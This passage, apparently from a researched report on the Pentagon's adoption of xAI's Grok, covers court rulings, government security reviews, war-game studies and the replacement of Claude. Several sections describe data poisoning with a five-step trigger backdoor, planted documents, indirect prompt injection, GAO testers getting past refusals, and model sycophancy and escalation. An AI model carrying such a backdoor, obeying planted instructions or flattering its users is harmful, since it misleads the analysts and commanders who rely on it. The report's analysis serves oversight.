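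The government had appealed on September 18, before that decision, treating the judge's delay as a refusal. Brown held that the appeal was premature, and the appeals court declined to pause her proceedings, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days after the ruling, the government filed a complaint asking Brown to declare that the suit cannot continue over its objection, again citing the military's use of Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

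On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Stan reports that she found the turbines were not exempt from permits as "mobile sources" and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are constitutional. She wrote that the state regulator's advice to xAI did not bind the court.

These rulings address who may sue and which permit rules apply. Brown has not decided what penalties or restrictions xAI should face, and her reported reasoning did not depend on whether Stanley was right about Grok. No later ruling is known. The military's need for Grok could still matter if she considers ordering the turbines stopped, because judges normally weigh the public interest before granting such an order. The NAACP's lawyers would then have a reason to ask what Grok did during those 96 hours.

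## Security reviews and controlled tests

Stanley swore that Grok supports targeting, but the published parts of his declaration include no measure of how often it is right. Other parts of the government had already examined Grok, mostly for safety and security. Almost everything public about their findings comes from a Wall Street Journal article published on February 27, 2026, four days after news of the classified agreement. Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes the article's opening, according to which the warnings came before the Pentagon decided to allow Grok in classified settings. The agencies have not published their reviews, and the Journal article doesn't identify which version of Grok any of them examined.

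### The General Services Administration's assessment

GSA tested Grok before offering it to agencies. According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025), GSA's AI safety team examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. The team tried to reproduce the failures and find their cause, and looked for systematic bias. GSA's data office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

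Even so, GSA kept Grok off USAi, the site where federal employees try out models. Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributed this to continuing safety tests. Early in 2026, officials were told to add xAI's logo to the site, but Grok was still missing when The Wall Street Journal checked.

By then a GSA team had sent the agency's leaders a much less favorable report. The team concluded that Grok's failures were not limited to unusual cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Unsafe compliance means doing what a user asks when the model should refuse. An unguarded configuration is presumably Grok without the filters and extra instructions of a finished product. If so, both GSA findings can be right, because the 2025 approval required agencies to follow guidelines and the later report described Grok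 without protections.

Other outlets' summaries of the Journal's article add that GSA found Grok too easily influenced by biased data or outside meddling (The New Republic) and too sycophantic (Wilkins, *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*). A sycophantic model tends to agree with its user, which may be only annoying in an office but is dangerous in targeting. An officer who already believes that a building is a barracks might ask Grok for supporting evidence and get a persuasive list that omits signs of civilian use, such as a playground.

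Ed Forst, who ran GSA, took the concerns to the White House, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later called a senior xAI executive. GSA did not withdraw Grok. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm, told the Journal that the agency had followed its procedures and would "keep it on schedule". GSA calls its catalog of approved products a "schedule", so he probably meant that agencies could keep buying Grok. He did not dispute the report's findings in the published part of his statement.

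### The National Security Agency's review

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's classified systems, conducted a classified review of several large language models in November 2024. People familiar with the review told the Journal that Grok raised particular security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not.

xAI had released Grok 2 that August and did not release Grok 3 until the following February, so the NSA most likely examined Grok 2 or something older. The finding was about fifteen months old when xAI signed its classified agreement, and xAI could have fixed the problem by then. Or it could not have, depending on what the problem was. A "security concern" might involve the model's behavior, the protection of its weights or the people who could read users' questions, and each would need a different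 remedy.

Other outlets broadened the finding. The New Republic called Grok "a bigger security risk than Claude", and Particle.news used a similar phrase. The Journal's sources had described problems that Grok had and other models lacked. That is not quite an overall ranking, because a model can have a serious flaw of its own and still do better than its rivals in other areas. The same sources said the review discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

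### The Pentagon's own objections

During the Biden administration, the CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok. The Journal's sources said this was because the office found it hard to trace the data xAI had used for training, thought Grok's safeguards were weak, and believed Grok did not meet federal standards for responsible AI. They said the office also thought xAI had done too little red teaming, in which a company attacks its own product to find weaknesses.

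Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, raised similar objections later. His team sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems and questioned whether the model was consistent with government ethics and standards. Johnson left in mid-February 2026, shortly before the classified agreement. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the push to expand AI. Asked about this, Johnson pointed to a LinkedIn post that praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations" but did not give Grok as the reason for his departure.

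It is unclear whether Johnson's team ran its own tests or relied on incidents that were already public. The memos are therefore better evidence that the Pentagon had received warnings than that Grok would fail at a particular military job.

### How xAI and the Pentagon replied

Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal. The only known account of xAI's side is the machine-written summary on Particle.news, which reported that the company told Wiles it had a separate platform for the government and was working on safety fixes. That account is thin, but the claim about a separate platform fits xAI's earlier descriptions of its government products.

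A separate platform would solve some of Grok's known problems. In her March letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cited a BBC report that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results. Google can't index conversations on a network with no internet connection. The government version could also omit the instruction that FedScoop linked to the antisemitic posts. Somebody had apparently added it to Grok's system prompt, the standing text given to a model before each conversation, and it told Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims.

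A separate platform can still run the same model. If xAI copied Grok's weights onto it, any faults from Grok's training would be copied too. xAI's reported reply does not make clear whether it did.

The most specific technical complaint in the Journal's article was about data poisoning. People who had reviewed Grok in a government setting said recent tests showed it was more susceptible to this than other models, but they gave no figures and did not describe the tests. The Pentagon's reply to the Journal, in which Parnell welcomed xAI, did not address this complaint, the NSA's review or Johnson's memos.

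### Poisoned training data

The Journal describes data poisoning as corrupting a model's underlying data sets. An attacker can plant false material in the model's training text or in documents it reads while answering a question.

An attack on training data might go like this:

1. The attacker writes a batch of ordinary-looking web pages or social media posts and leaves them where AI companies collect text.
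2. Each one contains an unusual phrase, the trigger, followed by the kind of response that the attacker wants.
3. A company collects them along with billions of other documents, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it tends to give that response after that phrase.
4. Testers who don't know the phrase see a model that behaves normally.
5. The phrase later appears in something the model reads, and its answer goes wrong.

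X is an obvious place to try this against Grok, because anyone can post there and X's terms let xAI train on public posts. Keeping the finished model on a closed network doesn't help much, because the weights copied onto it already contain the false association. A foreign navy could then put the trigger in its own radio messages, expecting US intelligence to intercept them and have a model summarize them.

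In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the long-standing assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In the main experiment, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger, then random fragments of words, so that a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

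The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Almost anyone could write 250 web pages, and that many poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

The researchers did not test Grok, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice. An attacker would gain much more from a model that wrote fluent summaries but left out one kind of missile, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could do that. The experiment does make the CDAO's old complaint about xAI's records more serious, because a company that can't trace where its training data came from will struggle to find a few hundred bad documents after something goes wrong.

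### Planted documents

A model that searches for documents is open to a simpler attack, because nobody has to interfere with its training. In the earlier invented example, an analyst asks whether a foreign navy has moved missiles to a northern port. The navy wants the answer to be no, so it feeds US intelligence five false reports that the missiles have left, perhaps through a double agent or on a radio channel it knows the Americans monitor. All five name the port and the missiles in plain terms, so their vectors are close to the vector for the analyst's question. The search puts them near the top of its results, and Grok reads them and drafts an answer whose citations are all correct, although the reports are false.

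Zou, Geng and colleagues measured an attack of this kind in *PoisonedRAG*, a paper from a 2025 computer security conference. They chose questions, picked a wrong answer to each, and wrote short texts in two parts. One part, which could simply repeat the question, made the search likely to find the text. The other led the model towards the wrong answer. When a database of millions of texts included five of these for each question, the models gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time.

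Five planted texts among five million are enough because the model reads only the few texts that the software passes to it. If the software passes it the five closest matches and four of them are planted, 80% of its evidence is false. Passing it fifty matches would dilute the false ones but add more irrelevant material.

The experiment favored the attackers in some ways. They knew the questions in advance, and the models were older ones that did not include Grok. A foreign intelligence service would have to guess what analysts will ask, although some questions, such as whether missiles are still at a site, are easy to predict. It would also have to get its reports past the officers who judge sources. Anyone can post on X, so an attacker could more easily feed false information to a version of Grok that draws on live posts. If a few dozen accounts posted the same old photograph of an explosion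 within ten minutes, a model might treat the posts as separate eyewitness reports.

A planted document can also contain an instruction, such as an order to ignore all other reports about the port. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, works when a model treats text it should analyze as instructions to follow. The "outside meddling" in GSA's reported finding could refer to this, but the summaries are too vague to be sure.

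Armies have long planted false reports, and intelligence agencies are experienced at catching them. Analysts learn which sources have been wrong before and who would benefit if a report were believed. Engineers can help by storing a reliability rating with each passage and showing it to the model, or by having the software flag several reports that appeared at about the same time. The danger is greatest if the search gives the model only the text, without those details.

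The only evidence that Grok is worse than its rivals is the reviewers' remark to the Journal. A fair comparison would put the same false reports into the same database and count how often Grok, ChatGPT and Claude each repeated them. If GSA or the Pentagon has done that, it has not released the numbers.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have published more about how language models behave in war games. Much of this work builds on a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes in detail. Eight copies of a model each played a country for 14 simulated days. Each game began in peacetime, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack, and each day the copies chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. Rivera and colleagues found all five models they tested prone to sudden escalation, in some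 cases to nuclear weapons.

Those models are long out of date. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer ones, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games and more than 300 turns, the models bluffed, reasoned about their opponents' beliefs, and developed recognizable styles of play. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence.

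That last result is relevant because officials reportedly thought Grok was well suited to playing the enemy in war games. Real governments sometimes back down. If the simulated enemy never does, a plan that relies on frightening the other side into retreat will fail in the game, and planners may wrongly discard it. But the models tested came from three other companies, and Grok may behave differently.

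Small changes to the setup can greatly affect a model's behavior. *Managing Escalation* repeated the earlier game with two simple changes that needed no retraining, and escalation fell substantially. This is encouraging for a military that wants to use these models, because a planning staff could make such changes itself, but the staff could also make a model more aggressive without intending to. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and investigates whether the cultural associations of another language (the subtitle recommends Japanese) can strengthen a model's restraint.

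Comparisons with people are less common. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same US-China crisis to language models and to national security experts. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the details of the scenario. This variability may be a worse problem than aggression for an officer using a model as an adviser, because consistently aggressive advice is at least predictable and the officer can discount it.

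None of these results comes from Grok. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, but a good score on it would not show that a model can read an intelligence report correctly. The games test what a model would do with power over a country, while Grok's reported work in Maven is closer to a staff assistant's.

### Intelligence analysis and target review

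No controlled test of Grok in intelligence analysis or target review is public, and the published war games are a poor substitute. For a useful test, evaluators could invent several hundred target files, put a known error in some of them, such as a school that an old record lists as a barracks, and count how many errors officers catch with and without Grok. The comparison matters because a model that finds 95% of the errors could still make the team worse if officers stop looking for the rest.

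A test of how often Grok misses dangerous errors would need to be large. If Grok misses the error in one of every 100 files that contain one, a trial with 100 such files has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of showing no misses, and the testers could easily conclude that it never makes the mistake. With 300 files, the chance falls to about 5%. A few successful demonstrations are therefore weak evidence about such mistakes, and even a 1% miss rate could matter in a campaign against 13,000 targets.

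### Congress's investigators test the public Grok

In the best-documented recent outside test that included Grok, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as an ordinary user of Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in spring 2026 without telling the companies. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), investigators asked two of the models for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack meant to cause economic damage. All four eventually gave information that outside experts judged workable, each in less than 12 hours.

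Each model also refused a request, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got around this every time. One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that its model had given harmless answers to about a third, refused a third, and responded to others by redirecting the user towards something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh pointed out that the investigators still got what they wanted.

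GAO removed the models' names from its account of each test, so outsiders cannot tell which results were Grok's. Ranking the models would be hard even with the names, because GAO tested each one only once and did not give them all the same task. Anthropic objected to this comparison. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, also describes the failure as common to all four models. The test is good evidence that a determined user could get past the public Grok's safeguards that spring, but it is not evidence that Grok's were the weakest. All four companies said they had since improved their products.

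The Pentagon wants a model that will help plan attacks when an authorized officer asks, so it would prefer to remove some of the refusals that GAO bypassed. It needs to know whether the model gives correct answers and whether an outsider can manipulate it. GAO's experts checked that the plans would work, but four successful plans don't show how often the model's answers are correct.

In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a product based on Grok for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chatbot had not met the department's requirements, but did not say which ones, according to *Grok falls flat in Washington undercutting SpaceXs AI growth story*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard. The requirements could have concerned accuracy or only unfinished paperwork, since xAI had just begun to seek FedRAMP High approval for civilian agencies.

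### Senator Warren's questions

On March 15, Warren wrote to Hegseth about the Journal's findings, asking him to answer by March 30 and to keep his replies unclassified wherever practicable. Her requests included a summary of every concern that GSA and the NSA had raised and an explanation of how the Pentagon had dealt with each. She also asked whether the Pentagon had required fixes for the problems described in Johnson's memos, and what would protect Grok from data poisoning.

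Warren asked what would keep Grok from causing or contributing to targeting mistakes. The word "contributing" usefully extends the question to cover a model that only summarizes a file. If she had asked only whether Grok selects targets, it would have been easy to answer no.

The testing she asked about is called test and evaluation, which in military purchasing means checking that a product does its job under realistic conditions. A security authorization would not answer her because it doesn't cover accuracy, as eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* notes of Grok for Government.

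No reply from the Pentagon has become public, though Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which can receive classified answers. Stanley touched on one of her questions in his declaration three months later, when he confirmed that Grok was supporting targeting in Maven. He did not describe any safeguards or tests in the published parts of the declaration.

Warren took her account of Grok's faults from the Journal and other news reports, so her letter adds no new evidence of them. But it does list what she, a member of the responsible committee, did not know.

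### From the public Grok to the government's version

How far these results apply to the Grok in Maven depends on which part of the product caused each one. Behaviors that come from training, such as agreeing too readily with the user, will probably carry over if the government version has the same weights, but may not if xAI retrained it on military material. Retraining could also introduce new faults, such as relying on old records because the officers in the training examples did.

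Faults in the public software around Grok are less likely to carry over to a classified network. A closed network keeps out ordinary internet users, and its software can check permissions and limit which documents Grok reads. But a false report can still arrive through normal intelligence channels. During GAO's tests, the companies' services could also block a request or suspend an account. A closed network removes that protection, so the Pentagon might have to do the monitoring itself on a Secret network.

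Of the tests run on the public version of Grok, refusal tests are the least reliable guide to the military version. Axios reported that xAI had agreed to lift its ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's work, so the military version may help with requests that the public version refuses. An experiment that found the public version too compliant could therefore understate the military version's compliance, though the Pentagon wants the model to comply with lawful orders.

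Test results can also be out of date. The NSA probably looked at Grok 2, GSA's safety team at Grok 3 and 4, and GAO at whichever version xAI offered the public in the spring of 2026. The Pentagon has not said which version of Grok is in Maven. Hegseth's January strategy called for the newest models within 30 days of public release. If the Pentagon keeps to that schedule, a two-month evaluation will describe a model the military has already replaced.

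## Deployment records from May 2026 onward

### The May agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon confirmed that SpaceX, the company behind Grok, would supply AI for its classified networks. Until then, the evidence had come from xAI's statements and anonymous officials. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection, a newer AI company. The Pentagon had named seven that morning and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

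Officials mentioned neither xAI nor Grok. But SpaceX had owned xAI since February, and Grok was xAI's main AI product, so the May agreement almost certainly covers Grok. Its effect is less clear. xAI had reportedly signed an agreement for classified systems in February, and the May agreement could have replaced that one, extended it to more networks, or been the same agreement announced again.

The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. DISA's published scale stops at Level 6, so officials presumably used "Level 7" to mean networks above Secret, such as JWICS. If so, the Pentagon had agreed to let xAI's owner work on Top Secret networks as well as Secret ones, though each service would still need its own security authorization.

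Officials wanted AI to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making", a description broad enough to cover both summarizing a night's patrol reports and ranking targets. They did not assign any task to a particular company. They limited the models to "lawful operational use", which is close to the "all lawful use" standard that xAI had already accepted. The word "operational" might make the limit narrower, but officials did not define it.

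The agreements are good evidence that the companies had permission to deploy their products, but poor evidence that the products had been installed. Officials wrote that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" them, and at least one of the eight, Reflection, may have had little to deploy because it had yet to release a model to the public. A month later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the same agreements as a step that "places advanced AI systems directly in the hands of our warfighters". That was true of Claude, which the military had used on classified networks for more than a year, but Claude's developer, Anthropic, was not one of the eight companies.

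The May release gave usage figures only for GenAI.mil, the unclassified site. More than 1.3 million people had used it in five months, writing "tens of millions of prompts". That is an average of between 15 and 76 prompts per person, or at most about one every two days. None of those prompts went to Grok, which was not yet on the site.

### The June memorandum

On June 5, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not name any company or add to the permitted uses of AI models.

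For Grok, the order mainly limits xAI. The company had accepted "all lawful use" in February, and the order would make it much harder to reverse that decision, for example by sending an update that made the model refuse to help with targeting. xAI would also need approval for useful repairs, such as changing the military's version after finding that somebody had poisoned Grok's training data. That is a modest burden on a closed network, where someone inside already has to install every update.

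Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policy. The order extends to subcontractors, and agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes this as a rule against companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and notes that many see it as a response to Anthropic. The text is broader, because the policy also calls for AI that is reliable and free of "ideological bias", so on paper a supplier that kept delivering an unreliable model could also lose its contract.

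Two of the deadlines concern targeting. Hegseth had 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. A looser directive could affect suppliers differently. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force in February, while the current directive would presumably govern Grok's use unless xAI obtained similar wording.

The other deadline gave the director of national intelligence, the NSA's director and Hegseth 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. According to Stanley, Grok was supporting targeting months before those methods were due. The Pentagon may have tested Grok another way, and officials can keep the new methods classified.

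Trump gave the agencies the same 120 days to start exchanging data and models for shared tasks across separately secured parts of their networks. This could eventually make it easier to connect Grok to another agency's intelligence records. The instruction, like Hegseth's January data order, does not give any particular model access to a database.

The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one. The Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was harsher, arguing that the text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Trump did not remove every guardrail, since he required rigorous testing and kept commanders accountable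 for how their people use AI. But the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so the agencies largely police themselves.

### Senator Warren's July letter

Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on July 6, this time about the contracts. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, whether their terms were identical, and how xAI's February terms differed from its May terms. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic. She wrote that despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard.

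Answers to some of her questions would reveal more about what Grok does than the contracts do. She asked whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of target selection, which tools it used and how, and how it checked the accuracy of their output. Stanley's declaration three weeks earlier had covered only part of this.

Warren also asked how the Pentagon chooses a model for a given job and what testing it does to compare models' accuracy. The answers could show whether Grok was in Maven because it performed well or because the Pentagon wanted another supplier. She pointed out that officials had cited only the amount of use as evidence of success when they announced the May agreements. Her criticism is fair, since a heavily used tool can still give wrong answers.

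She asked for replies by July 20, unclassified as far as practicable. Hegseth has given no known public reply.

### Grok for Government on GenAI.mil

On August 31, the Department of War opened Grok for Government to Pentagon staff on GenAI.mil, for use with unclassified data up to Level 5. The release came seven months after the date Hegseth had promised in January. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil became available the same day.

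Most of the features are typical of office software. "Deep-thinking inference" presumably means that the model spends longer on hard questions before answering. A "persistent project" presumably keeps files and earlier conversations together, so users don't have to upload the same files again. Officials named only market research and supply-chain management as tasks, not intelligence analysis or targeting.

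Officials also announced that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users out of more than three million staff. They gave this figure on the day Grok arrived, so it counts people who had come to the site when Gemini was its only model, rather than people using Grok. It includes both daily users and people who logged in only once, out of curiosity or because Hegseth had told everyone to. Growth had slowed from more than 250,000 new users a month before May to about 100,000 a month over the summer.

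The best-known success on GenAI.mil came before Grok joined the site. SecureWorld (2026) repeated an example from congressional testimony, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The work usually takes six to nine months and a larger staff. The credit presumably belongs to Gemini and the people who used it, but the example suggests what Grok could do there, because an operations order is a long document that staff assemble from other documents.

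Two officials talked to Vincent about GenAI.mil in September. One had banned staff from bringing in any work they had not run through AI at least once. The other was paying for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes with it what took four hours on government systems, a difference the official blamed on tools missing from GenAI.mil. Their accounts are fair evidence that people were giving the site real work, but neither official is quoted on Grok in particular, so the accounts don't show how much of that work went to Grok.

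Lopez, a reporter for the Pentagon, suggested that the three models would give staff a "first, second and third opinion". Comparing their answers could catch some mistakes, such as a wrong total that only one model produces, but it is less useful when the models share a source of error. If a logistician gives all three the same outdated stock list, they will probably give the same wrong answer, and the agreement could make it look more reliable.

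Less is clear about how Grok handles staff members' questions than about how ChatGPT does. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, ChatGPT Mil keeps data inside its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models. The Department of War made no such promise about Grok in its August release. The contract may well include one, but six senators had asked in February who could see the logs, and the department could easily have answered them at the launch.

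### The move off Claude

The August launch was only part of the change on the classified side, because the Pentagon was also removing the model it had relied on most. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Stanley said on March 17 that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran. Work to install a different model was under way.

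Stanley's estimate also bears on the declaration he signed in June. In the third week of the war, he said the products supporting operations were Anthropic's and had yet to be replaced, which is further evidence that Claude did the language work in the opening strikes.

The services moved at different speeds. Three days after Stanley's comments, Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). They could decide this before a replacement was ready because much of Maven works without a language model.

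Removing Claude was slow partly because engineers had built it into many separate tools and had to take it out of each one. Even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon "takes months and months and months", one expert told Scientific American. The magazine added that every model fails in its own way, so people who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would have to start again. As a hypothetical example, an officer who knew that Claude tended to leave dates out of its summaries would not know what Grok leaves out.

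On June 8, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, though Tech Times is a weaker source than the defense press. A week later, Stanley described Grok as already supporting missions in Maven. Both accounts could be right if Grok was in use in Maven while officials tested it elsewhere.

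Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10. He said that all the work in Maven and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. Michael did not explain what he was counting. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10% could include some of the most heavily used or the hardest to change.

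Michael praised Grok only for its speed. He said that Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic", but he did not report that anyone preferred Grok's answers. The comparison with Claude was probably unfair, since the Pentagon had little reason to keep updating a model it was removing. Michael had also led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a motive to present the change as an improvement.

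Officials have not published a list of which model took over which task, and one may not exist. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download. The people who build an application choose its model, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Grok's share of the classified work would therefore depend on many separate choices and could change from month to month without any announcement.

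Sankar also gave the best available evidence on whether the Pentagon met its deadline. Asked about Claude on CBS on October 11, he said, "It's already been replaced," and added that the change had not affected operations. He is well placed to know about Maven, but Michael said Maven had finished the switch months earlier. The unfinished tenth was outside Palantir's software, so his statement is weaker evidence there. The Pentagon probably met the deadline or came close, but no official is known to have confirmed it.

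The courts did not clear Claude to return in time. Anthropic was fighting the supply chain risk label under two laws. A district judge ruled in late August that the label was "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported, but an appeals court sided with the Pentagon a month later, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If both courts had ruled for Anthropic, Grok might soon have been competing with Claude again in Maven.

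No official is known to have disclosed a new role for Grok between October and early December. In its October court brief, xAI claimed that US forces rely on Grok for targeting, a role Stanley had already described.

### The case for several suppliers

Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company can change from month to month. If the Pentagon had picked a model that then fell behind, he said, troops would have been stuck with it. This argument for using several models doesn't depend on Grok being the best of them.

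The argument is sound, and the long removal of Claude supports it. An office that can switch models in its software within a day is much less vulnerable to a refusal, a bankruptcy or a lawsuit. But the same argument weakens the government's claim to the court in Mississippi that it badly needs Grok. If the Pentagon could replace Claude, its most deeply embedded model, without affecting operations, it could presumably replace Grok too. However, officials had months to plan the move off Claude, and losing a supplier overnight would be harder.

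Having more suppliers also means more testing, because each model needs its own tests and may need them again with each new version. When something goes wrong, investigators have to find out which model produced the answer. Officials have described at length how quickly they can add models but have published almost nothing about how they compare them, which is what Warren was asking about.

Sankar's example of what AI has done for targeting gives critics of the speed a good reason to worry. Planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, he said, and one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike:

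(4 × 60 × 60) seconds ÷ 1,000 strikes = 14.4 seconds per strike

Fourteen seconds is too short for anyone to check whether a building is still a barracks. Sankar rejected the idea that AI was "picking the targets" and described targeting as a process, so other people may have examined each target earlier. In that case, his four-hour figure leaves out much of the work; otherwise, the time was saved partly by skipping checks. He did not attribute the time saved to Grok or any other model.

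### Permitted, installed and used

The table lists each entry at the furthest stage its evidence supports. A contract counts as permission even when the security authorization is not public.

| Network | Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | December 22, 2025 | The Department of War announces an agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil | Permitted |
| Unclassified | August 31, 2026 | The Department of War opens Grok for Government to staff at Level 5 | Installed |
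| Unclassified | September 2026 | Officials describe their work on GenAI.mil to Vincent, but are not quoted on Grok | Probably used, amount unknown |
| Classified | February 23, 2026 | The New York Times and Axios report an agreement, citing unnamed people | Permitted |
| Classified | About March 16, 2026 | An official reportedly calls Grok onboarded but "not yet being used" | Installed at most |
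| Classified | May 1, 2026 | The Department of War announces an agreement with SpaceX for Levels 6 and 7 | Permitted |
| Classified | June 15, 2026 | Stanley swears that Grok supports targeting and other missions, as Fields reported | Used in Maven |
| Classified | September 10, 2026 | Michael tells reporters that Maven's users find Grok faster than ChatGPT and Claude | Used in Maven |
| Classified | October 11, 2026 | Sankar lists xAI among the Pentagon's current suppliers, as Stan reported | Used, tasks not given |
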